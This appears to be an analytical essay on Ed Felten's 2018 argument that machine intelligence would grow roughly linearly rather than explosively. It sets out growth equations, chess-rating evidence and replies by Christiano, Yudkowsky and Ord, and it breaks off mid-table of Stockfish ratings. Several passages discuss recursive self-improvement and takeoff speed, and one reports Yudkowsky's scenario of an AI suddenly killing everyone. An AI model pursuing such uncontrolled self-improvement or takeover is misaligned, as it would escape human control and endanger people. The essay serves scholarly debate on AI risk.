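# Ed Felten's argument that the singularity is not a singularity

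## What Felten set out to refute, and why he rules out infinite growth

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines begin to improve so fast that people can no longer understand or predict what follows. The idea rests on a feedback loop. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Some people who take this loop seriously expect it to quickly raise machine intelligence far above the human level. Others expect each improvement to be harder to make than the last, so that progress stays gradual.

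Edward Felten, a longtime professor of computer science at Princeton, is one of the doubters, and he explained why in four short blog posts in January 2018. According to Offchain Labs' page *Ed Felten*, he was Deputy United States Chief Technology Officer at the White House from 2015 to 2017. While there, he co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A footnote in that report contains an early form of the argument in his posts. It calls it "far from certain" that explosive growth in machine intelligence is likely or even possible, and describes a gradual increase that continues after machines overtake people as another plausible outcome.

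### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this loop in 1965, and Felten quotes it in his first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human beings far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

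Good's premises describe a sequence of machines, each better than the last, but don't specify how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. If each machine improved by half as much as the one before it, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first, even if the sequence never ended. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on quantities that Good did not estimate, and Felten's argument addresses those quantities.

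Felten credits Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, with first calling the event a singularity, and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* with popularising the term. In mathematics, the term applies where a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. Vinge used it more loosely. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, a web essay critical of the term, reproduces his 1993 description of a point where "our old models must be discarded", which is a limit on prediction and doesn't require infinite growth. Kurzweil made a claim about the growth curve itself. According to Bess's summary in *Appendix L*, he held that the pace of the year 2000 would fit the technological achievements of the whole twentieth century into twenty years, and that the process would double again in fourteen years and then in seven. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is faster than exponential.

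### The four posts

Felten wrote for Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and asked readers for comments because he was trying out arguments for a longer essay. In the first post, published on 3 January 2018, he dismisses infinite growth. In *Singularity Skepticism 2*, published a day later, he starts with exponential growth as "the obvious hypothesis", but then argues from the record of computer chess that machine intelligence might grow barely faster than linearly. That conclusion depends on a condition he finds very plausible but does not claim to have proved.

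On 8 January, in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten answered readers who objected to his way of measuring chess skill. The fourth post, on 10 January, turns to tasks such as image recognition, where the natural measure is the share of wrong answers. His simple model assumes people keep doing a task until the machine makes fewer errors than they do. The machine adds no value before then and delivers most of its possible benefit soon afterward, so over a long period the value created looks like a single step up.

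Felten promised two more arguments that he never published on the blog. On 4 January he said he would show that believers in the singularity have trouble explaining why it has not happened already, and on 8 January he postponed this to another post. On 10 January he announced a discussion of how separate AI tasks connect. The next entries in his list of posts are about blockchain, a new policy clinic and data breach notices. He returned to AI in 2021 as co-host of a podcast, *A.I. Nation*, which covered automated decisions and their place in everyday life, according to Clack (2021) in *Hello, World*.

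### Savings accounts and Moore's Law

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its present size. Felten's example is a bank account that each year earns 1% of its current balance. The growth rate, 1% a year, and the equivalent doubling time, about 70 years, stay constant as long as the growth is exponential. His other example is Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, or grow about 60% a year. Felten estimates that it had held for roughly fifty years, or 33 doublings, and had multiplied computing capacity about ten billion times.

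An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every period, so no point on it is special, and Felten therefore denies that exponential growth implies an explosion. In the second post he remarks that nobody with a 1% savings account lives through a "wealth explosion". He doesn't think a high growth rate is enough to imply an explosion either. He grants that Moore's Law mattered a great deal, but denies that it "fundamentally changed the nature of human existence", since people still have to turn computing power into things they care about, such as health. He thinks those efforts all run into sharply diminishing returns, so that each equal increase in computing brings less improvement than the one before.

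The comparison is weaker evidence about Good's loop than it looks, because human engineers led the design of each new generation of chips during those fifty years. Moore's Law shows what happens when people make a tool ten billion times better, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the tool takes over the designing.

### The case against a literal singularity

A literal singularity is a finite date at which a growth curve goes to infinity. Exponential growth can't produce one, because the doubling time would have to keep shrinking until it reached zero. Felten argues against this possibility in one short paragraph. He knows of no theoretical basis for expecting it, and he holds that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially over time. He adds that even "ordinary" faster-than-exponential growth does not produce a literal singularity.

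That last remark is correct, but it creates a problem for his second post, published the next day. Felten begins that post by repeating that the growth rate will not literally become infinite, but a few lines later he writes as though he had ruled out all faster-than-exponential growth. That is a much larger class, which includes every curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking while the quantity stays finite at every date. His only argument against those curves is the empirical claim that almost nothing behaves this way.

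Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the claim in a comment under the first post. Christiano granted that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but argued that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Christiano gave the example of population, whose annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and eventually to 1%. Converting these rates into doubling times shows the scale of the change and allows a comparison with Felten's own examples.

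| Growth per year | Doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 69,000 years | Christiano's earliest rate for population |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | a later rate for population |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | a later rate again |
| 1% | about 70 years | recent population growth; Felten's savings account |
| 10% | about 7 years | Christiano's first hypothetical future rate |
| 60% | about 18 months | Moore's Law |
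| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's second hypothetical future rate |

The savings account, Felten's example of growth too dull to notice, pays a thousand times the rate at which the human population once grew. Christiano thought that technological progress would slow and resources would run short at some point, and did not expect growth rates to rise forever. The open question was whether growth had already reached its limits or could still climb to 10% or 100% a year. Christiano wrote that most people would count a very large rise in rates as a singularity. Such a rise would certainly meet the definition at the top of Felten's post, which describes change too rapid for people to understand its implications and does not mention infinity. Felten replied to two other commenters under the post, but not to Christiano.

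### How good is the historical evidence?

The best-known version of Christiano's point comes from the economist Michael Kremer. In a 1993 paper, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Kremer examined about a million years of population and economic growth and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time. The explanation is a loop much like Good's, with people in place of machines. More people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. In Kremer's equations, population and productivity follow a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a finite date.

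Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind this picture in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for it. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better archaeological datasets are, if anything, slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. Kremer's model may also stop predicting hyperbolic growth when Garfinkel estimates a key parameter from more recent data. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he considers a one-off transition between two steady rates at least as consistent with the evidence as a long acceleration.

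One commenter agrees that the population estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of half in the figure for the year 1 would upset the comparison with earlier growth. But the commenter argues that discarding those estimates also removes some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration, and that a separate exponential for each era fits the reliable figures, those after 1500, badly. A model that joins several exponentials also has more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

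Felten's generalisation is weakened whichever side of this dispute is right. On Kremer's account, the human economy grew faster than exponentially for most of its history, while on Garfinkel's it moved at least once from one exponential to a much steeper one. A single jump is a weaker precedent than a doubling time that keeps shrinking, but it still gives no reason to expect machine intelligence to grow at one fixed rate. The same history does support Felten's case against infinite growth. Garfinkel notes that Kremer's trend would have produced infinite growth rates in the early twenty-first century had it continued uninterrupted, but the trend ended well before then.

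### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation covers most of the cases at issue:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a positive constant. The growth exponent p determines how strongly that speed depends on the system's current capability.

At p = 0 there is no feedback, and A grows linearly. When p is between 0 and 1, each gain in capability speeds up progress less than proportionally, and A grows more slowly than any exponential. At p = 1/2, for instance, it grows as the square of time. At p = 1 the speed of improvement is proportional to A, as in the savings account example, so A has a constant doubling time of 0.69/k.

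When the exponent p is above 1, the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), rises as A rises, and the curve reaches infinity after a time of 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, an exponent of 2 gives a literal singularity after one year, and even an exponent of 1.01 gives one after a hundred years. Kremer's finding, a growth rate proportional to size, corresponds to p = 2.

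So does an example that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, published in 1985. It starts from computers that double in speed at regular intervals thanks to the work of human researchers, and supposes that AI systems running on those computers take over the work. Once the computers are twice as fast the researchers think twice as fast, and they need half the time for the next doubling. In Ord's retelling the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year. The total is

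2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and at the end of year 4 the model has infinitely fast computers. Felten said that he knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity. Here was one, more than thirty years old, though Ord describes the literature it belongs to as little known.

The series must eventually fail because the doublings become too short. The tenth takes about a day and a half. The twentieth takes two minutes, during which people or machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Ord adds that sustaining Moore's Law has required ever more researchers and capital, and that physics ultimately limits computing speed.

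### What a literal singularity requires

With the equation above, every value of p that makes growth faster than exponential also produces a literal singularity. Ord shows that this isn't true of every formula. Suppose the speed of improvement is some other function of capability, f(A). The time needed to climb each small step is then the size of the step divided by f(A), and there is a literal singularity only if these times, added up all the way to infinite capability, have a finite total. The total is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A. In the second case capability grows doubly exponentially, as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date.

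This middle zone is narrow among smooth curves, but Ord's main result is that it becomes the normal case once one accounts for the fact that improvement comes in rounds. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start designing, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If a system starts with capability A = 1 and adds A² in each year-long round, its capability after successive years is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very fast but never becomes infinite, because any date has only a finite number of rounds before it and each adds a finite amount. The smooth version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at the end of the first year.

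A literal singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. The generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that the rounds' total length is finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. If the nth round takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take about 20 months. If it takes 1/n years, the generation time still shrinks towards zero, but the total length grows without limit, so there is no literal singularity, however much each round adds. When the condition holds, the gains can be tiny, as long as capability rises without bound. Solomonoff's series meets both requirements on paper.

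Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades to design, and a better method for a model's main training run may take months. Some changes, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. With such a limit on generation times, growth would speed up while AI systems replaced human researchers and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, growth could settle into a much steeper exponential, and it would eventually level off at some ceiling.

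Felten is right to rule out infinite growth, except in certain measures that can become infinite harmlessly, such as the average time between errors in a system that stops making any. Ord's generation time supports this conclusion better than Felten's own argument does. But few people hold the view Felten refutes. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite; those who use models that reach infinity at a finite date take that date as a sign that the model will have failed by then.

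Felten then concludes that growth can be at most exponential. This does not follow from the absence of a literal singularity, and it leaves out how fast exponential growth can be. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings happen as before, and after that computing speed doubles every month. Growth never becomes infinite and eventually becomes exponential, yet the ten-billion-fold increase that took Moore's Law fifty years would take a little over six. Good claimed only that machines would far surpass human intelligence, and growth like this could prove him right.

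None of this makes such acceleration likely. Ord points out that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve beyond that range. This applies to Christiano's population figures as much as to Felten's impression that such growth hardly exists. Felten's equation for machine design, in which intelligence improves at a speed proportional to its own logarithm, neither depends on his exclusion of the faster curves nor is supported by it. His case for slow growth therefore has to rest on how hard it is to design a better machine.

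## Felten's feedback equation and the replies to it

In his second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten supposes that machines do take over the design of their successors and asks how fast they would then improve. After arguing that exponential growth need not amount to an explosion, he gives the example of computer chess, where exponentially better inputs seem to have brought only linear gains in performance. If designing machines is like that, a more intelligent machine would be only a slightly better designer. There would be no explosion, and the growth of machine intelligence would be "barely more than linear".

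That conclusion is conditional. Felten also judges the condition "very plausible" and places the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. The conditional is mathematics that anyone can check, and a reader can accept it without accepting either of those two claims.

Even if growth is only exponential, whether it is harmless depends on the doubling time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the undelayed neutrons had reached the same ratio by themselves, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second,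 and the 14 doublings of those 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

### From the logarithm to T log T

Let I stand for a machine's intelligence. If its skill at design rises with the logarithm of I, and its successors improve at a speed proportional to that skill, then

dI/dt = k log I

Each doubling of intelligence adds the same fixed amount to the speed of improvement. Felten states without derivation that intelligence I then grows like T log T, where T is the time needed to reach a given level. That time is the sum of all the small steps dI, each divided by its speed k log I. Because the logarithm changes so slowly, the sum is close to I/(k log I) once I is large, which rearranges to I ≈ kT log I. For large T, log I is nearly the same as log T, and replacing one with the other gives Felten's result.

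Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 10 on some scale and at first improves by 1 a year. Those two figures fix the constant k for any law of this kind, but the laws give different growth after that.

| Speed of improvement proportional to | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant (no feedback) | 20 | 60 | 1,010 |
| log I (Felten) | 22 | 90 | about 3,000 |
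| √I | 23 | 123 | about 26,000 |
| I^0.9 | 26 | 577 | about 260 billion |
| I (exponential) | 27 | 1,484 | about 3 × 10^44 |
| I² | infinite | – | – |

The rows for √I and I^0.9 also describe diminishing returns, since each further point of intelligence adds less to the speed of improvement than the one before. With the square root, intelligence after t years is 10(1 + t/20)². With the power 0.9, it grows with the tenth power of time and multiplies 58-fold in 50 years, compared with ninefold under Felten's law. Diminishing returns of this kind keep growth below any exponential, but Felten needs the logarithm to keep it close to linear.

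The logarithm is a much stronger assumption than it may seem. Under a square-root law, inputs that double every year still produce performance that doubles every two years, which is exponential growth at a lower rate. Felten assumes that exponential inputs stop producing exponential gains at all. In his next post on the CITP blog, he restates this more loosely, saying that exponential improvements in inputs "sometimes" lead to less-than-exponential improvement in performance. Allowing any less-than-exponential result weakens his argument little, because every law that fits the description still gives growth only slightly faster than linear in the long run. The word "sometimes" weakens it more, because machine design may not be one of the cases.

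### Is the logarithm plausible?

Felten regards the returns to machine design as a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computation can achieve as its resources increase. He says that he has studied the subject "more deeply than most humans" but doesn't elaborate. The usual argument for logarithmic returns is that a design with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n versions, so a designer who tries them all needs twice as much computing power for each added choice. The 33 doublings of Moore's Law would allow 33 more choices.

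But engineers don't design things by trying every version. Many of the best-known hardness results in complexity theory are about the worst case or about finding the exact best answer. A machine designer only has to beat the last design, and can exploit regularities in the problem. Felten doesn't cite a theorem that covers this easier task. His expertise is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but he gives readers no way to check it.

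A month before Felten's posts, Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, who had written an essay calling an intelligence explosion impossible. Chollet cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Yudkowsky answered that "all possible problems" include worlds without patterns, while the real world is full of patterns that a general learner can use. Felten's appeal to complexity theory is more careful than Chollet's use of the theorem, but it has the same gap between what is hard in general and what is hard for an engineer.

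Whether the burden of proof falls on believers in the singularity depends on what they assert. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and a serious possibility of logarithmic returns is enough to refute that certainty. Felten goes further and asks believers to explain how machine design could sustain the feedback loop at all. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), writing that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". It is fair to ask anyone who predicts an explosion to justify their growth assumptions, and equally fair to ask it of anyone who predicts growth like T log T, which is just as definite a forecast. Yudkowsky remarks that every argument for an explosion, when negated, is an argument that there will be no explosion, and that people seldom examine the negated versions as closely.

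### Researchers whose brains never improved

The best-known replies to this kind of argument were not written in response to Felten. Both of Yudkowsky's texts predate Felten's posts, and Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, published seven weeks after the second post, is aimed at people who expect a more sudden change than Christiano does. The direct replies came in reader comments, including one by Christiano on the CITP blog about the long history of accelerating growth.

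Yudkowsky had described a version of Felten's argument before Felten made it, and called it "intelligence fizzle". In Yudkowsky's version, an AI invests an amount of work w in improving itself and gets back log(w). It reinvests the gain and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. The sequence settles almost at once. If w is 1,000, the first three values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Felten's version is milder, because in his equation the gains accumulate and intelligence rises without limit.

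Yudkowsky's main answer is that all known technological progress comes from "essentially constant human brain architectures". People have used the gains from farming, science and computing for many things, but they could not use them to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. Past growth curves therefore show what designers of fixed ability achieve. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power kept to the same trend after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, since chips improve because engineers think about them, not because time passes. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience the time from Socrates to Turing in under 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to develop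 the next generation of chips.

Felten's equation lets the designers improve, and this reply doesn't dispute his mathematics. But if their intelligence is held fixed, the right-hand side of the equation is constant, and intelligence grows only linearly. Under Moore's Law, which Felten calls the best historical analogy, designers with fixed brains produced exponential growth. Yudkowsky argues that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevents an explosion would also wrongly imply that human engineers could get only less-than-exponential gains out of computing.

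The difference this makes is enormous. Suppose that designers of fixed ability achieve a fixed *percentage* gain each year, and that this percentage rises with the logarithm of their intelligence. The equation becomes

dI/dt = kI log I

which is Ord's example of growth that outruns every exponential without becoming infinite. A machine that starts at 10 and first gains 1 a year would reach about 590 million after 50 years, where Felten's equation gives 90. Skill at design is logarithmic in both cases. Felten's result therefore needs a second assumption, that a designer of given skill adds a fixed number of points a year and not a fixed percentage.

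Felten could defend that assumption in two ways. First, intelligence isn't the same as computing power. He thinks chess shows this, because computers' skill at the game grew linearly while their computing power grew exponentially, though that depends on how one measures skill. Second, the researchers' brains may have stayed constant, but Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more research hours and money into each generation of chips. Part of the exponential growth in computing power must have come from that investment, although by Yudkowsky's account computing power still doubled faster than the investment did.

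Yudkowsky accepts diminishing returns in places. In the MIRI reply, he guesses that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, but who still had to wait for their experiments, might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold. This barely weakens his case, because speeding up an already exponential process fiftyfold is still a drastic change. He also broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at a roughly steady pace while the effort put into it has grown. He blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified mind to avoid the problem. This is the weakest part of the reply, because the same facts fit the simpler explanation that discoveries get harder to make.

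### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as positive evidence against the logarithm. If each equal gain in intelligence took ten times the effort of the one before, each improvement in the brain should have taken evolution longer than the last. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains did not have to grow exponentially either, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

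A second version of the argument relies on energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a more efficient way to do the same thinking evolved, brains could either shrink and use less energy, or use the same energy to think more. If the returns to thinking diminished sharply, brains should have shrunk. They grew, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

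Yudkowsky admits that the comparison of intervals is heavily simplified. No scale exists on which the two steps between species are equal, and the evidence stops at human intelligence, which is where Good's loop is supposed to begin. The evidence also shows how natural selection improved brains from outside, but little about how much better a brain becomes at designing other brains. Still, it counts against the general principle behind the fizzle, that increasing intelligence *always* requires exponentially more effort. Felten's claim about machine design is narrower and could still be true.

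### More machines instead of better ones

Felten's equation covers how intelligent a machine is but not how many machines there are. Michael Morehouse, a reader, raised this in a comment on the CITP blog. He argued that once a machine plays nearly perfect chess, people can make unlimited copies of it, so the number of machines could keep growing after their ability stopped improving. Felten answered that nobody was making those copies because more chess players would change very little about human life. Morehouse replied that a machine able to pick stocks or run an economy would be different.

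In a simple model economists use, if each machine earns enough to pay for more machines, their number grows exponentially even if none of them gets smarter. If they also improve, however slowly, growth is faster than exponential. The economist Robin Hanson worked out an example in which firms can turn computers directly into skilled labour by running copies of human minds. Yudkowsky reports that the economy in Hanson's model doubles within months, although no mind in it is smarter than the smartest human.

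So machine intelligence could grow like T log T while the world changed very fast. This wouldn't be Good's explosion, which requires machines far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky expects improving minds to achieve more than adding minds, and points to the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who were coordinating their moves online. But the amount of machine labour also affects how fast life will change, and Felten's conclusion doesn't limit that amount.

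### Takeoff speeds

By the time Felten wrote, people who expected AI to transform the world already disagreed about takeoff speed, or how quickly and abruptly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson had long argued for a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over that role with *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018.

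Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes 23 years to double. Christiano calls this a "slow" takeoff, but it is slow only compared with a fast takeoff, in which output doubles within a year without a four-year doubling first. He reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so arrives first, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already have almost as large an effect. Likewise, a weaker system would also improve itself, but more slowly. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

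Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how such a loop could build up. Today's coding assistants might do 1% of the work of creating a new AI system, later ones 2%, 5% or 50%, and eventually all of it. If the automated share took no time, research would run 1% faster at first, twice as fast at 50% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. A steady rise in the share would therefore produce a continuous curve that becomes very steep near the end.

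Historical growth gives Christiano's four-to-one pattern some support. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, though it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. Daniel Kokotajlo considered this a possible exception but did not count it as a true one, because output had already doubled once in the 1,200 years up to the year 1200 and had then fallen. The figures for such early periods are very uncertain, so they are only weak evidence.

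### The shape of growth and its abruptness

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued about the essay directly. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, without a period of very rapid growth first, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. He did not deny that every invention has forerunners, but argued that something can come very close to a breakthrough and still have little effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was very nearly self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano found the chimpanzee comparison weak, because evolution never selected apes for doing science, while developers will try to make every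 generation of AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's aims don't matter here, because a small change to an ape's brain did bring a huge gain in general ability, which shows that such changes exist.

Unlike Felten, both men think that AI will speed up its own improvement. They disagree with each other about how smoothly a gain in ability turns into an effect on the world, which the shape of the growth curve doesn't determine. An exponential can be too gentle to notice, as with the savings account, and a slow curve can have a sudden effect if it crosses a threshold, such as the point where a machine becomes good enough to replace a person.

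Felten's equation addresses only whether improvement feeds strongly on itself. It argues against both Yudkowsky and Christiano on that question, but doesn't bear on their disagreement about abruptness. In Felten's fourth post, on Freedom to Tinker, a smooth exponential fall in the error rate produces an abrupt step. If errors halve every two years, half of the machine's total benefit arrives in the first two years after it overtakes people, and three-quarters in the first four.

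## Whether computer chess supports the premise

Felten's only data for logarithmic returns come from computer chess. A graph in his second post on the CITP blog shows the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially. Felten says that the algorithms improved at a similar pace. His T log T result follows if machine design works the same way.

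### Sixty years of chess programs

Other records show much the same trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses a list of programs tested on standard hardware, treats the ratings as a linear trend and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The longest record, in Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), runs from 1957, when a program on an IBM mainframe could first play a full game, to 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while the programs' computing power grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

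Each extra move a chess program looks ahead multiplies its work by about the same factor. If each player always has 10 possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan recounts early tests in which the program Belle played against itself at different depths. Each extra move added about 200 Elo points, although a follow-up found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. So up to that depth, each time computing power was multiplied by a given factor, the program's rating rose by roughly the same number of points.

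Chess algorithms improved over the same decades as hardware, so the 88% doesn't mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates the two contributions separately for the program Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, while a good desktop processor had become only about eight times as fast at running the program. By that estimate, faster hardware accounted for 30–50% of the progress.

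Better algorithms matter to Felten's analogy because finding them was part of the work of designing chess programs. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the final choice, effectively reduced the number a program had to consider to about six. Later shortcuts reduced it to below two. A search of a billion positions looks about 6 moves ahead if each position leads to 35 others, 12 moves ahead if it leads to six, and 30 if it leads to two. Felten's equation depends on how much better a more intelligent designer would be at finding such shortcuts, but his graph shows only how well programs play as their hardware and algorithms improve.

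### Elo and ExpElo

Readers objected that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In his third post on the CITP blog, Felten describes an alternative he calls ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating, which makes the same predictions from the ratio of the two players' ratings. If a player with twice the opponent's ExpElo scores two points for every one the opponent scores, each doubling takes 120 Elo points. Felten estimates that chess programs historically gained about 50 Elo points a year, so their ExpElo doubled every 2.4 years.

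Felten accepts that the two scales are equally good mathematically, and that the same trick turns any linear measure into an exponential one. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. These are good reasons to rank people by Elo, but they don't show that going from 3000 to 3200 takes as much added intelligence as going from 1400 to 1600. Sami Liedes, a reader, objected that chess results only put players in order, so any numbers attached to that order are arbitrary. Felten answered that this was "arguably correct for chess" and pointed to other tasks with a clearer measure, such as image recognition. His answer concedes a lot, because the chess graph was his evidence for the logarithm.

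Switching to ExpElo still doesn't make chess evidence for an explosion. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, ten times the computing power gives about four times the ExpElo, so ExpElo is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the 0.6. If an exponent of 0.6 replaces the logarithm in Felten's equation, a machine that starts with an intelligence of 10 and at first gains 1 a year reaches about 160 after 50 years. It reaches 90 under the logarithm, and both kinds of growth are slower than any exponential.

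Thompson and colleagues also found logarithmic returns in weather forecasting, where ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. This scale is less open to dispute because degrees are not logarithmic, so weather may be a better example for Felten than chess.

Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. He therefore thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess was linear or exponential. But the choice of scale can't create or remove a literal singularity as long as the two measures always grow without bound together, because if one reaches infinity at a finite date, the other must too.

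Felten's equation for a machine's intelligence I, dI/dt = k log I, illustrates this. Suppose someone else measures the same machines by J = e^I. J then grows at J times the speed of I, and I is the logarithm of J, so

dJ/dt = kJ log log J

The percentage growth rate of J is k log log J, which keeps rising, so J outgrows every exponential. For the machine that starts at 10, J increases 2.8-fold in the first year and about sevenfold in the fiftieth, while I rises from 10 to 90 over the fifty years. But because I is finite at every date, J is too.

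"Barely more than linear" is therefore true of I but not of J, although both describe the same machines. To conclude that there would be no explosion, Felten needs a reason to think I better indicates what those machines could do.

### How close programs are to perfect play

Felten also argues that chess ratings will soon stop rising on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player, Alice, chooses a non-optimal move in 1% of positions and each game lasts 50 moves. She then makes an average of one error every two games. Felten takes this to mean that she plays half of her games perfectly, and in those games even a perfect opponent can only break even with her. If she loses all the others, she still scores 25% of the points, which corresponds to a deficit of 191 Elo points, so she is at most 200 points below perfect play. Felten's rounding is cautious, because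 if her errors are independent, she plays 0.99^50, or about 60%, of her games perfectly, and the deficit is at most about 145 points.

The 1% error rate is the weak point, because Alice may err that rarely against ordinary opponents, but a perfect one could steer the game towards the positions she handles worst. Peter Gerdes made a similar objection in a comment on Regan's blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017). Regan's estimate that perfect play would be rated no higher than 3500 or 3600 relies on a different assumption, that a slightly randomised version of a top program would score at least 10–15% against any strategy. This would put perfect play at most 300 to 380 points above the randomised version. He added that a program able to score over 90% against that version would prove him wrong.

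Felten compared the figure of 3600 with ratings of around 3400 for Stockfish and 3500 for AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. At 50 points a year, AlphaZero had two years of growth left, and Felten predicted that performance would "flatline within a few years". But he appears to have mixed two rating lists. Elo predicts results only from the difference between two players' ratings, so each list can set its own overall level. Regan used a list that put Stockfish at 3226, and in one calculation he rated AlphaZero 100 points higher. On that scale AlphaZero was about 270 points below 3600, or five and a half years of growth. It would have scored 17% against perfect play, rather than the 36% Felten calculated.

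### The forecast after eight years

Comparing versions of one program on a single rating list is a fair test of the forecast. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on the same processor with the same openings. It uses three time limits, each with a small amount of time added per move.

| | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 (February 2018) | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
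| Stockfish 14.1 (October 2021) | 3448 | 3579 | 3606 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |
| Points gained per year, 2018–2021 | 98 | 78 | 56 |
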